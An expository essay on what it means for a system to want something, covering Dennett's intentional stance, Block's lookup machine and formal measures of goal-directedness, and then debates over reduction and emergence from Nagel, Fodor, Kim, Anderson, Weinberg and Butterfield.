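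Both sides can agree that we can infer little about the whole from a part's ignorance. Searle accepted that brains understand things, although no neuron does. He attributed this to particular causal powers of brains that a program lacks, but he didn't say what those powers were. According to the systems reply, the room might understand even if the man inside doesn't, but the reply gives no positive grounds to think that it does. We can find positive evidence of wants in the functional sense by checking whether some state of the system steers its behaviour towards tea in varied circumstances. A room that only exchanges notes can ask for tea but has few other ways to pursue it.

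### "Sufficient complexity"

Another complaint is that "emergence" is a word for what we can't explain. McClelland (2010) notes that people often define an emergent property as one that no component has. By that definition, we can call wants emergent without knowing how they arise.

Science and Culture Today objects to Suri's suggestion that conscious pleasure and pain may be possible only in brains "of sufficient complexity". Hurricanes, economies and the internet are all very complex, and hardly anyone thinks they have minds. The objection is correct but limited. Saying that a car moves "because it is sufficiently complex" would not explain why it moves, even though a car does need quite a few parts.

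Suri thinks a particular organisation matters, not just complexity, as the same article acknowledges. In this organisation, networks of neurons keep sending signals in both directions. This is a mechanism for represented goals, and the toy network is a very small example of it. "Drink" and "hold" keep a goal active because each sends signals to the other, and adding a thousand units without such a loop wouldn't help.

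The reply is much weaker for conscious pleasure and pain. The toy network has signals in both directions, yet few people would believe that it feels thirsty. Suri can answer that feeling requires far more units and connections, but the same complaint would then apply, because he would have to explain how the additional ones produce a feeling. Some philosophers argue that no account of organisation could explain feeling.

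### Wanting without enjoying

Thirst can involve a tendency, a represented goal and a felt desire, and these can occur separately. Someone may drink more on hot days without noticing, which is a tendency. Someone who goes back to the kitchen for a glass of water she left there has a represented goal, because her memory of the glass guides her while it is out of sight. Her thirst may also feel unpleasant, which is part of a felt desire.

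These mechanisms explain tendencies well. For thrashing and the walker, we can derive the tendency from the parts in a few lines. The mechanisms also explain how a simple represented goal is possible, though how a brain stores a goal such as becoming a doctor is a much harder question. None of them explains why a desire should feel like anything.

Experiments on rats give some reason to distinguish wanting from liking. In 1989, Kent Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all of the nerve fibres that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to parts of the rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube. But when the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats do. Berridge concluded that wanting food and liking it depend on partly different processes in the brain. However, licking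 is a behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what, if anything, the rats felt.

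## When does a system really want something?

The toy network's "drink" unit counted as a goal because of what switched it on, what it led to and what switched it off. We seldom know such things about people, animals or machines, so we judge what they want from what they do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argued that a system has beliefs and wants if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by supposing that it has them. On this view, judging wants from behaviour is not a second-best method.

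### Three stances

Dennett compared three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume it will work as designed. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

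| Stance | Thermostat set to 20 °C | Chess computer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | As the room cools, a metal strip bends until it closes a switch | Voltages on the chip change as the laws of electricity require |
| Design | It turns the boiler on below 20 °C | The program searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest score |
| Intentional | It wants the room at 20 °C and believes the room is colder, so it will turn the boiler on | It wants to win and knows that taking the knight would cost it a rook, so it will leave the knight alone |

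The intentional stance saves hardly any effort with the thermostat, which is so simple, but it saves a great deal with the chess computer. Nobody could predict the computer's next move from the voltages, and predicting it from the design would mean carrying out the program's search ourselves. The intentional stance only requires a knowledge of chess. It usually narrows the options to a few moves rather than one. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

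The design stance fails when the thing breaks. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, we have to go back to physics. The intentional stance can fail even when nothing is broken, because nobody is perfectly rational. Someone may renew her gym membership every year and never go. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about whether she wants to exercise.

A system can want something in this sense without being conscious. Seager (2006), in *The Emergence of Consciousness*, notes that it is natural to say a chess computer took a pawn in order to threaten a knight, and that such explanations don't depend on consciousness.

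One objection to the intentional stance is that it seems to work for everything. If we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and chose its wants to fit. But this reply seems to make wants depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without ascribing wants to it, and a much cleverer being might be able to predict us in the same way.

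### What would the Martians miss?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from the particles alone. To them, we would be like thermostats. So do we have wants only from the point of view of beings as limited as ourselves?

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. If the Martians don't know this, they don't understand what happened, just as someone who thinks only one make of spark plug could work doesn't understand an engine.

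Dennett also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success without these calculations would look like magic to him.

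The contest shows how much calculation the intentional stance saves, but Nozick had already granted that. The stockbroker example is better evidence for Dennett, for the same reason as Putnam's pegs. Many different movements have the same effect on the market, and that remains true however much the Martians can calculate. Dennett adds that Martians who make theories and bets must at least regard themselves as having beliefs and wants.

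### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed as a general test that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item.

His example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If a printer gets 1 per cent of the dots wrong, we can describe the result with the rule for the stripes and a list of the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 90 bits. Even if the rule takes another 100, the whole description is less than a quarter as long as the full list.

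Some of Dennett's pictures are much noisier, and for these it matters how we describe the exceptions. If 10 per cent of the dots are wrong, listing 90 exceptions at ten bits each takes 900 bits, which saves nothing. We could instead number all the possible sets of 90 exceptions and send the number of the right set.

| Dots wrong | Exceptions | Listing each exception | Numbering the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
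| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 70 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 418 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 725 bits |
| 33% | 300 | 3,000 bits | 821 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 895 bits |

With the second method, we also need about ten bits to give the number of exceptions, plus the bits for the rule. If a third of the dots are wrong, this method still gives a shorter description as long as the rule takes less than about 70 bits. If half are wrong, it doesn't, so by Dennett's test the stripes are gone, even though the same program printed the picture. The 25 per cent row shows why he says a shorter description only has to exist, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

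We can't shorten the message by calling the picture "F" and sending one letter, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

Two people may find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones sees stripes in an array of dots and bets on each dot by following them, expecting to lose a third of the time. Brown has noticed some order in the exceptions and uses a more complicated rule that fails only 5 per cent of the time. Dennett says both patterns are real, because both people will get rich. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones may be able to place more bets. Similarly, when we predict what people will do, we accept some errors in return for speed.

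A glider in the Game of Life passes the test easily. Dennett's most extreme example is a Life pattern that plays chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a general-purpose computer would cover about 10 trillion cells. Someone who knew how to read the chess-playing pattern could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of generations.

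The test isn't specific to wants, since stripes pass it too. Dennett needs the further claim that the best short descriptions of some systems mention beliefs and wants. The test also has a loophole. "It is playing chess" is a very short description, but turning the system's states into chess moves may take a long and contrived codebook. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) closes this loophole by taking into account how hard the system is to interpret. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret its states.

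### Does a want have to be something in the head?

Jerry Fodor agreed that we predict people very well by ascribing wants to them, but thought this success needed an explanation. For example, a stranger phones from another state, you agree on a flight, and on the day the stranger is waiting at the airport, as you expected. Fodor argued that this works because the stranger's behaviour is caused by representations in the brain, which are rather like sentences in an inner language. On his account, to want tea is to have a representation of getting tea that plays the causal role of a desire.

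Fodor also argued that wants are made of reusable parts, as sentences are. This would explain why anyone who can want the dog to chase the cat can also want the cat to chase the dog. That ability would be a strange coincidence if each want were just a separate pattern in behaviour.

Dennett suggests that Fodor could appeal to the noisy pictures. The program behind them contains the rule for perfect stripes, and the noise comes later. Fodor could argue that the brain might likewise contain equally clear wants, which tiredness and distraction partly hide. Dennett replies that order doesn't always come from a stored rule. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but those principles aren't written in the wings. Similarly, the chess program brought its queen out early without containing a rule to do so. But a represented goal, such as finding a key that isn't in the house, is harder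 to explain this way.

Dennett agrees that what is inside matters for complicated systems. We could connect a thermostat's switch to a water tank or a train, and it would control the water level or the speed instead, so it hardly has beliefs about *heat*. But if we gave it eyes to spot people shivering, a knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would need a much more complicated interior and could do almost no other job without being rebuilt. Dennett concludes that his test, though it looks only at behaviour, puts a "severe constraint" on what a genuine believer can be like inside.

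### Block's machine

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It may decline tea, explain why and joke about it half an hour later, all by looking up its lines. Block concluded that a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its behaviour, and not just on what the behaviour is. Most people would also say that a machine that declined tea in this way had no views about tea.

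Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine. If the other person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and the conversation has 20 turns, the list must cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, even with only one stored answer to each remark. This is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything that holds such conversations must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs far less storage.

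Block had anticipated Dennett's reply. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle. He seems right. If the machine has no wants, then wanting must involve more than predictable behaviour. But the reply shows that behaviour can be good evidence of wants in the systems we actually meet.

Chess endgame tables are small versions of Block's machine. They store the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program can play these endings perfectly by looking up each move. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win will predict its moves well. However, the goal did shape those moves at an earlier stage, because programmers created the tables by working backwards from checkmate. The tables also don't cover positions with eight pieces. If a want has to steer behaviour in varied circumstances, this limit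 is a reason to test a system on cases that its makers could not have listed.

### Could it turn out that nobody wants anything?

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and wants may not exist. He regards our everyday talk about them as a theory of what causes behaviour, and a poor one. It explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and it doesn't fit well with neuroscience. Scientists may therefore stop believing in wants, as chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, rather than find out what they are made of.

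Churchland didn't deny that the theory is useful. Dennett quotes him calling it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". But a false theory can make good predictions, as Ptolemy's astronomy did by placing the planets on circles that don't exist.

Churchland and Fodor largely agree that wants would have to be sentence-like states in the brain. If neuroscientists found nothing like sentences there, Fodor's theory would be in serious trouble, and Churchland could say that there are no wants. For Dennett, the word "want" picks out a pattern in what people do, so the discovery wouldn't matter as long as the pattern remained. Churchland's argument is therefore a greater threat to Fodor than to Dennett. It is also unclear why an account of wants should have to explain sleep, which Churchland faults folk psychology for failing to do.

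In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert argues that there is no "personal level" of beliefs, wants and conscious experiences separate from the unconscious processing that psychologists and neuroscientists study. Many philosophers think there is, but scientists' best models of behaviour mix ingredients from both supposed levels. For example, a model of how fast people press a button may include both how much they care about accuracy and how noisy their visual signals are. These ingredients can differ without belonging to separate levels, just as solids and gases differ without occupying separate levels of nature.

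On Rupert's view, wants may well appear in the best models. But if he is right, someone's beliefs and wants alone will rarely be enough to predict what she does next, because that also depends on other processes. This fits Newell's admission that his knowledge level often gives no prediction.

### Agents and devices

If a model should include wants only when they improve its predictions, we can try to measure the improvement. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the path of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a "device", whose next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, or an "agent" that is heading for one of the balloons but may make mistakes.

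The method uses Bayes' rule to compare the two explanations. If we start out thinking they are equally likely, the odds between them are the ratio of the path's probabilities under each. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 if the triangle was an agent and about 1 in 77 million if it was a device. The odds were therefore about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.

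| Path | Favoured explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

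The odds depend heavily on which explanations we compare. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents could never change goals, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one, but when they allowed agents to change goals, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. They also classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals they considered. They accept that the probability is subjective.

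### How much does the mouse want the cheese?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming it serves a particular goal. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They write the goal as a utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. They then consider imperfect cheese-seekers that choose each move with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where a larger β means the seeker pursues the cheese more reliably.

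1. They choose the β that best predicts the mouse. Here it is ln 2, which makes the probability of moving towards the cheese 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.
2. They average the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each actual move: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
3. They subtract the score for random guessing, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as easy to predict from where the cheese is.

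In a larger grid, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for ideal behaviour fell as they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score also depends on which goals we allow. If "make exactly these moves" counts as a goal, every fully predictable system gets the highest possible score. For this reason, they say, measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little.

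This measure and the comparison of agents with devices both use only behaviour, so they would give Block's machine the same score as a person who said the same things.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse in a simple maze might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead to the same moves. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about wants, though, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, and a different program might have succeeded.

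We can learn something about why a mouse goes after cheese by changing its situation. If it ignores cheese after a meal of seeds, it was probably hungry before. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition by Kenton and colleagues that also relies on changing the situation: an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects.

### Does it depend on the frame of reference?

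Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement can settle whether a system is an agent until we have made some choices of our own. They start from four conditions that a system must meet, and claim that each depends on such a choice:

- *It has a boundary.* We can draw the boundary of a thermostat around the sensor alone or include the boiler.
- *It is the source of its actions.* Whether it is depends on which causes we include in the model. *Agency in Physics* (2020) makes a similar point about a gas that someone compresses with a piston. We call the person an agent because we leave out the physical causes of the push, but wind could compress the gas too.
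- *It has a goal.* A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20 °C" fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C perfectly. To exclude it, we need a rule about which goals are meaningful.
- *It adapts.* A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always follows the same rule, so we can count it as adaptive or not.

One possible test for whether a system has a goal comes from biology. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats goal-directedness in living things as activity that tends to keep the organism viable. By that standard, a bacterium swimming towards food may have a goal, but a thermostat does not, because it does nothing to maintain itself.

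Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and say that a formal proof is still to come. They make a good case that we must make choices, but they go further and call these choices arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat. Some choices also lead to better predictions than others, which is how Dennett would choose between them. If we open a window in winter, the working thermostat will turn the boiler on and the broken one will do what it always does, so describing both as wanting the room at 20 °C leads to a wrong prediction about the broken one.

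## Can higher-level facts be reduced to facts about the parts?

Suppose we can predict very well what a woman will do by ascribing wants to her. A reductionist may still say that the facts about her wants are just facts about her neurons, or about her atoms. This could mean any of three things:

1. *Composition.* Everything consists of physical parts, and every event is a physical event.
2. *Derivation.* Someone could in principle derive every higher-level law from the laws that govern the parts.
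3. *Strategy.* Scientists should look for explanations at lower levels.

A person can accept the first of these claims and reject the other two, though people often treat each claim as implying the next. An epidemiologist may believe that viruses and patients are made of atoms, doubt that anyone could derive the laws of epidemics from atomic physics, and spend her time studying who meets whom. Even if she thought the derivation was possible, she might get better results from studying contacts.

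### Deriving the gas law

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this rule to illustrate the simplest kind of reduction. Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, sour things contain hydrogen ions, and the bubbles contain carbon dioxide. Given these facts, the cooks' rule follows from chemistry.

Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), defined reduction as explaining a theory or a set of laws with another theory, usually from a different field. He thought this raised no special puzzle when both use the same vocabulary, as when Newton's mechanics explained Galileo's laws of falling bodies. The puzzle arises when the higher-level law contains a word that the lower-level theory lacks. Mechanics has no word for temperature, so no law about temperature can follow from mechanics alone. Deriving such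 a law also requires a *bridge principle*, which connects the missing word to the lower-level vocabulary.

The derivation of the gas law in an earlier section hid this step by defining temperature as m⟨v²⟩/3. Without that definition, mechanics gives us only

PV = (2/3)N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule),

because the mean kinetic energy is m⟨v²⟩/2. Experimenters with thermometers had found that PV = NT, in the same units as before. The bridge principle is

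mean kinetic energy = (3/2)T,

and if we substitute this into the first equation, we get the gas law.

Nagel imagines a man who has learned about temperature only by using a mercury thermometer. When he hears that the temperature of a gas *is* the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, he wonders what people who have never heard of molecules are talking about when they say some milk is at 10 degrees. The best answer is probably that they are talking about a state of the milk, and that physicists later discovered what this state consists of. The bridge principle seems to be a discovery, because we can test it. It implies that helium atoms at 27 °C have a typical speed of about 1,370 metres per second, and physicists have been able to measure atomic speeds since Otto Stern did so in 1920.

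The derivation also relies on several assumptions that are not laws of mechanics:

- The molecules are perfectly elastic spheres of equal mass.
- They are tiny compared with the distances between them.
- They exert forces only when they hit each other or the walls.
- Their positions and velocities have no preferred place or direction.

The last assumption is statistical. The laws of mechanics allow every molecule to move parallel to the floor, in which case the gas would put no pressure on the ceiling. The second and third assumptions are false of real gases, so the law is only approximate. Carbon dioxide that is close to liquefying takes up much less room than the law predicts. Defenders of reduction count this as a success, because the derivation shows where the law should fail.

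The bridge principle also doesn't cover everything that has a temperature. The radiation inside a hot, airless oven has a temperature but contains no molecules.

### One science for everything?

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam proposed that all the sciences might one day reduce to the physics of elementary particles. They distinguished six levels: particles, atoms, molecules, cells, many-celled organisms and social groups. In a *micro-reduction*, a theory about the parts explains everything that a theory about the wholes explained. Micro-reductions are cumulative, so if psychology reduces to the behaviour of neurons, and that reduces to chemistry, then psychology reduces to chemistry. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it would be absurd to try to explain even the simplest fact of psychology directly from subatomic physics, but not absurd to do it in stages.

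They admitted that nobody had established this, but offered several kinds of evidence for it. One was past success, such as Watson and Crick's model of DNA, which explained how cells copy hereditary information. Another was that things at each level seem to have existed before things at the next level up, so it is natural to explain the later things by the earlier ones. They added that no accepted scientific theory had ever come from the belief that some phenomenon was irreducible.

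Oppenheim and Putnam's evidence was weakest for human societies. One of their few examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In 1965, for instance, the United States replaced the silver in its quarters with copper and nickel. Old and new quarters bought the same amount, so people spent the new ones and kept the old ones, and the old ones soon disappeared from circulation. This explanation relies only on what individuals prefer and can do, so Oppenheim and Putnam counted the law as reduced.

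### What is money made of?

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used the same law to argue against reduction. He accepted that every payment is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. But some payments involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. To reduce economics to physics in the strict sense, we would need a bridge law that gives one physical kind to which all payments belong. All we could offer is a list of beads, or bills, or cheques, or any other form of money that anyone *could* use.

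Fodor objected that the list of beads, bills and cheques doesn't describe a physical kind, because the kinds of a science are those that appear in its laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but Fodor denied that this combined statement is a law. Similarly, no law of physics is about things that are either beads, bills or cheques.

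Fodor thought psychology was in the same position as economics. By 1967 Putnam, whose peg example appeared earlier, had turned against reducing mental states to brain states. He pointed out that reducing pain in this way would require a physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. According to Fodor, psychology and economics are separate sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and not just because neurons are too small to observe easily.

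The two sides disagree less about Gresham's law than it seems. Oppenheim and Putnam reduced it only one level, to individual people, while Fodor asked about reducing it to physics. Oppenheim and Putnam also used a looser definition of reduction, in which the lower-level theory must explain the same observations but doesn't need a matching term for every higher-level one. Fodor acknowledged that he was attacking a stronger claim than many philosophers defended. He did not object to looking for the physical mechanisms behind each form of money, and thought this was the main point of reduction.

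### Jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that many different physical states might realise pain, but drew a different conclusion. His example is jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green. Then we check the records and discover that every piece was jadeite. We would have no evidence at all about the colour of nephrite. So "jade is green" isn't one law about jade, but two separate claims about different minerals. (Much real jade is white or lavender, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

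Kim argues that pain may be like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. Suppose experiments on people show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If Martians feel pain but have very different brains, we shouldn't expect the same result from them, because the human result depends on how human brains are wired. This is a problem for Fodor, because if the list of physical states that realise pain is too mixed to appear in a law, and being in pain is just being in one of those states, then pain seems too mixed to appear in a law as well.

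Kim therefore expects *local reductions*, in which human pain reduces to human neurobiology, reptile pain to reptile neurobiology, and so on. We would still have the concept of pain, but it might not pick out any single property in nature. One objection is that even two people's brains may differ too much for this. Kim replies that neuroscientists evidently find enough similarity within a species to make their research worthwhile. If they didn't, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain. (Kim had a separate argument about whether wants can cause anything if neurons already do all the work.)

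Fodor answered in *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years* (1997). He argued that jade is just jadeite or nephrite, so nothing else could be jade, whereas new kinds of creature could have pain because it is not defined by a list of brain states. We have to find out by experiment whether what we learn about pain in one species holds in another. Geologists make useful generalisations about mountains, although mountains are made of many kinds of rock. Fodor admitted that he didn't know why such varied mechanisms should produce such stable patterns, or, as he put it, why there is anything except physics.

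Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, thinks Fodor wavered between two views. One is that we couldn't do science without higher-level vocabularies, and the other is that the laws stated in them hold in addition to the laws of physics. Loewer finds the second view implausible.

Temperature shows that a kind with very different realisers can still appear in laws. As Kim would expect, it reduces differently in a gas and in radiation. But a gas and the radiation around it settle at the same temperature, and the laws of thermodynamics cover both, so physicists don't treat temperature as they would treat jade.

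The ten coins suggest when a finding about one system will hold for another. Experiments with the coins can teach us something about molecules in two connected chambers, because the rule for the count follows from how the items switch, one at a time, whatever the items are. Similarly, if being in pain means having a state that plays a certain role, then whatever follows from the role will also be true of Martians. We have to check anything that depends on the wiring again in each species. Kim's law about anxiety might follow from the role or depend on the wiring, and neither his argument nor Fodor's can settle which.

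### "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson fully accepts reductionism, the claim that everything obeys the same basic laws, and thinks nearly all working scientists do too. He argues against what he calls the *constructionist* hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe.

Anderson wanted to rebut the opinion that only particle physicists and a few others study anything fundamental. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy from particle physics through chemistry and biology to the social sciences, in which the things each science studies obey the laws of the science below it. But he denied that psychology is just applied biology, or biology just applied chemistry, because each level needs new concepts that are as hard to find as those of the level below.

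Anderson's reason is *broken symmetry*, which he explains with molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The top is negative and the base is positive, so the molecule has an electric dipole moment. Anderson found this strange as a graduate student, because his professor was proving that nothing has one. The laws that govern the molecule are the same for a pyramid and its mirror image, and a state that never changes must have the same symmetry as the laws.

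The solution is that the pyramid keeps turning inside out. The nitrogen atom passes between the hydrogen atoms to the other side, by a quantum effect called tunnelling, about 30 billion times a second. The state that never changes is an equal combination of both pyramids, and it has no dipole moment.

| System | Does it turn into its mirror image? |
|---|---|
| Ammonia | About 30 billion times a second |
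| Phosphine (phosphorus in place of nitrogen) | Yes, but more slowly |
| Phosphorus trifluoride (fluorine in place of hydrogen too) | Not at any rate that anyone had measured |
| Sugar, with about 40 atoms | Never in practice |

(Anderson put phosphine's rate at a tenth of ammonia's, which is much too fast. In 2016 Clara Sousa-Silva and colleagues reported that attempts to observe the effect in phosphine had so far failed.)

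Size makes such a difference because the rate of tunnelling is roughly proportional to e⁻ˢ, where s increases with the mass that has to move and with the height and width of the barrier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that s is 10 for a light molecule and 60 for a heavier one. The heavier molecule's rate is then lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, so if the light one turns inside out 30 billion times a second, the heavier one does so about once in 5,500 years. The law is the same for both molecules, but a chemist can treat the heavier one as having a permanent shape.

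Most large things are less symmetrical than the physical laws that govern them. Living things make sugar molecules that all twist the same way. When chemists make sugar from simpler ingredients, they usually get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules, so the symmetry is preserved on average. Large objects can lose symmetry even without living things. Some crystals have a dipole moment, and although the reversed crystal would have exactly the same energy, no random jolt would reverse the whole crystal within the age of the universe.

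Anderson challenges his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without thinking of the molecule as a pyramid. He adds that the difference between broken and unbroken symmetry is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. To derive such behaviour from the basic laws alone, he says, we would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one. Physicists knew all the laws relevant to superconductors, which carry current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained superconductivity.

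This is good evidence against always working upwards from the basic laws. It is weaker evidence that higher-level laws can't be derived, because the tunnelling formula is part of quantum mechanics and explains why ammonia turns inside out and sugar does not. Once someone had thought of the right concepts, other physicists could connect them to the laws. Anderson seems to agree, since he says that building up from the parts is nearly impossible but analysing a whole into parts can be very fruitful. He praises the reduction of genetics to biochemistry, and objects only to molecular biologists who want to reduce everything about people, including religion, to "only" chemistry.

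### Where explanations lead

In 1987 Anderson's fellow Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg testified to Congress in favour of building the Superconducting Super Collider, an enormous particle accelerator. Anderson opposed the project, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Weinberg defended reductionism as a claim about explanation. Asking why chalk is white leads to the colours of light its molecules absorb. Asking why they absorb those colours leads to electrons and nuclei, and further questions lead to the laws of particle physics. Weinberg observed that all such chains of questions seem to converge at one point, and he called particle physics more fundamental because it is closer to that point.

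He agreed that physicists would explain the newly discovered high-temperature superconductors without help from particle physics. But he expected that, whatever new ideas this took, they would ultimately derive the phenomenon from known properties of electrons, light and nuclei. He had a similar answer about thermodynamics. Its laws apply to steam engines and even to black holes, but to explain why they hold for a particular thing, we have to look at what it contains.

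So the two physicists agreed about most of the facts but used "fundamental" differently. Weinberg meant that explanations in other sciences lead back to a science, while Anderson meant that it requires new ideas as deep as those of any other science. Superconductivity research can be fundamental in Anderson's sense and not in Weinberg's, and neither sense is enough to decide whether an accelerator is worth several billion dollars.

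### Levels in the map

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made the stronger claim in his essay "Reductionism" (2008) that levels exist only in our models of the world, not in the world itself. An engineer may use one model for the airflow around a Boeing 747 and another for the metal in its wings, but nature doesn't have separate laws for wings. As far as we can tell, there are only the fundamental particles and forces.

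Yudkowsky recalls a man who believed that Einstein's theory would give the wrong answer for an artillery shell, because shells obey Newton's laws instead. But at 1,000 metres per second, relativity changes Newton's answer by only a few parts in a trillion. Newton's laws are a good approximation, and we use them because they are easier. In Yudkowsky's view, planes do have wings, but the wings consist of particles and aren't something extra.

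This is a useful warning against treating a change of vocabulary as a change in the world. But it leaves out something Fodor cared about, which is that the world determines which simplified descriptions will work, even if the world itself has no levels. As the coins showed, we can choose a description but not whether it is closed.

### Having both

In "Less Is Different" (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argued that emergence is compatible with reduction, contrary to what many of these arguments assume. He uses "reduction" much as Nagel did, to mean deriving one theory from another with the help of suitable definitions. He counts behaviour as emergent if it is novel compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and robust, so that it stays the same when the details change.

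One of his examples is a roulette wheel. Suppose the pockets alternate between red and black, and the croupier's habits make some stopping points more likely than others. For instance, suppose the ball always stops within one turn of where a red pocket begins, and the probability density falls steadily from its highest value there to zero at the end of the turn. With k pockets of each colour, the probability of red works out as

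1/2 + 1/(4k).

With one pocket of each colour, red comes up 75 per cent of the time. With 18 of each, this falls to about 51.4 per cent, and with 500 it is 50.05 per cent. As the number of pockets grows without limit, the probability approaches one half, as it does for any other smooth pattern of habits. We derived this behaviour in full, even though it is novel, since the wheel with two pockets doesn't have it, and robust, since the croupier's habits stop mattering.

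Butterfield stresses that the new behaviour appears, to a good approximation, well before the limit. This helps with Anderson's worry about infinity, since a wheel with infinitely many pockets, or an infinite crystal, doesn't have to exist to be a convenient approximation to a large finite one. However, the argument doesn't reconcile reduction with the strong emergence that C. D. Broad had in mind, which rules out deriving the behaviour of the whole from facts about its parts.

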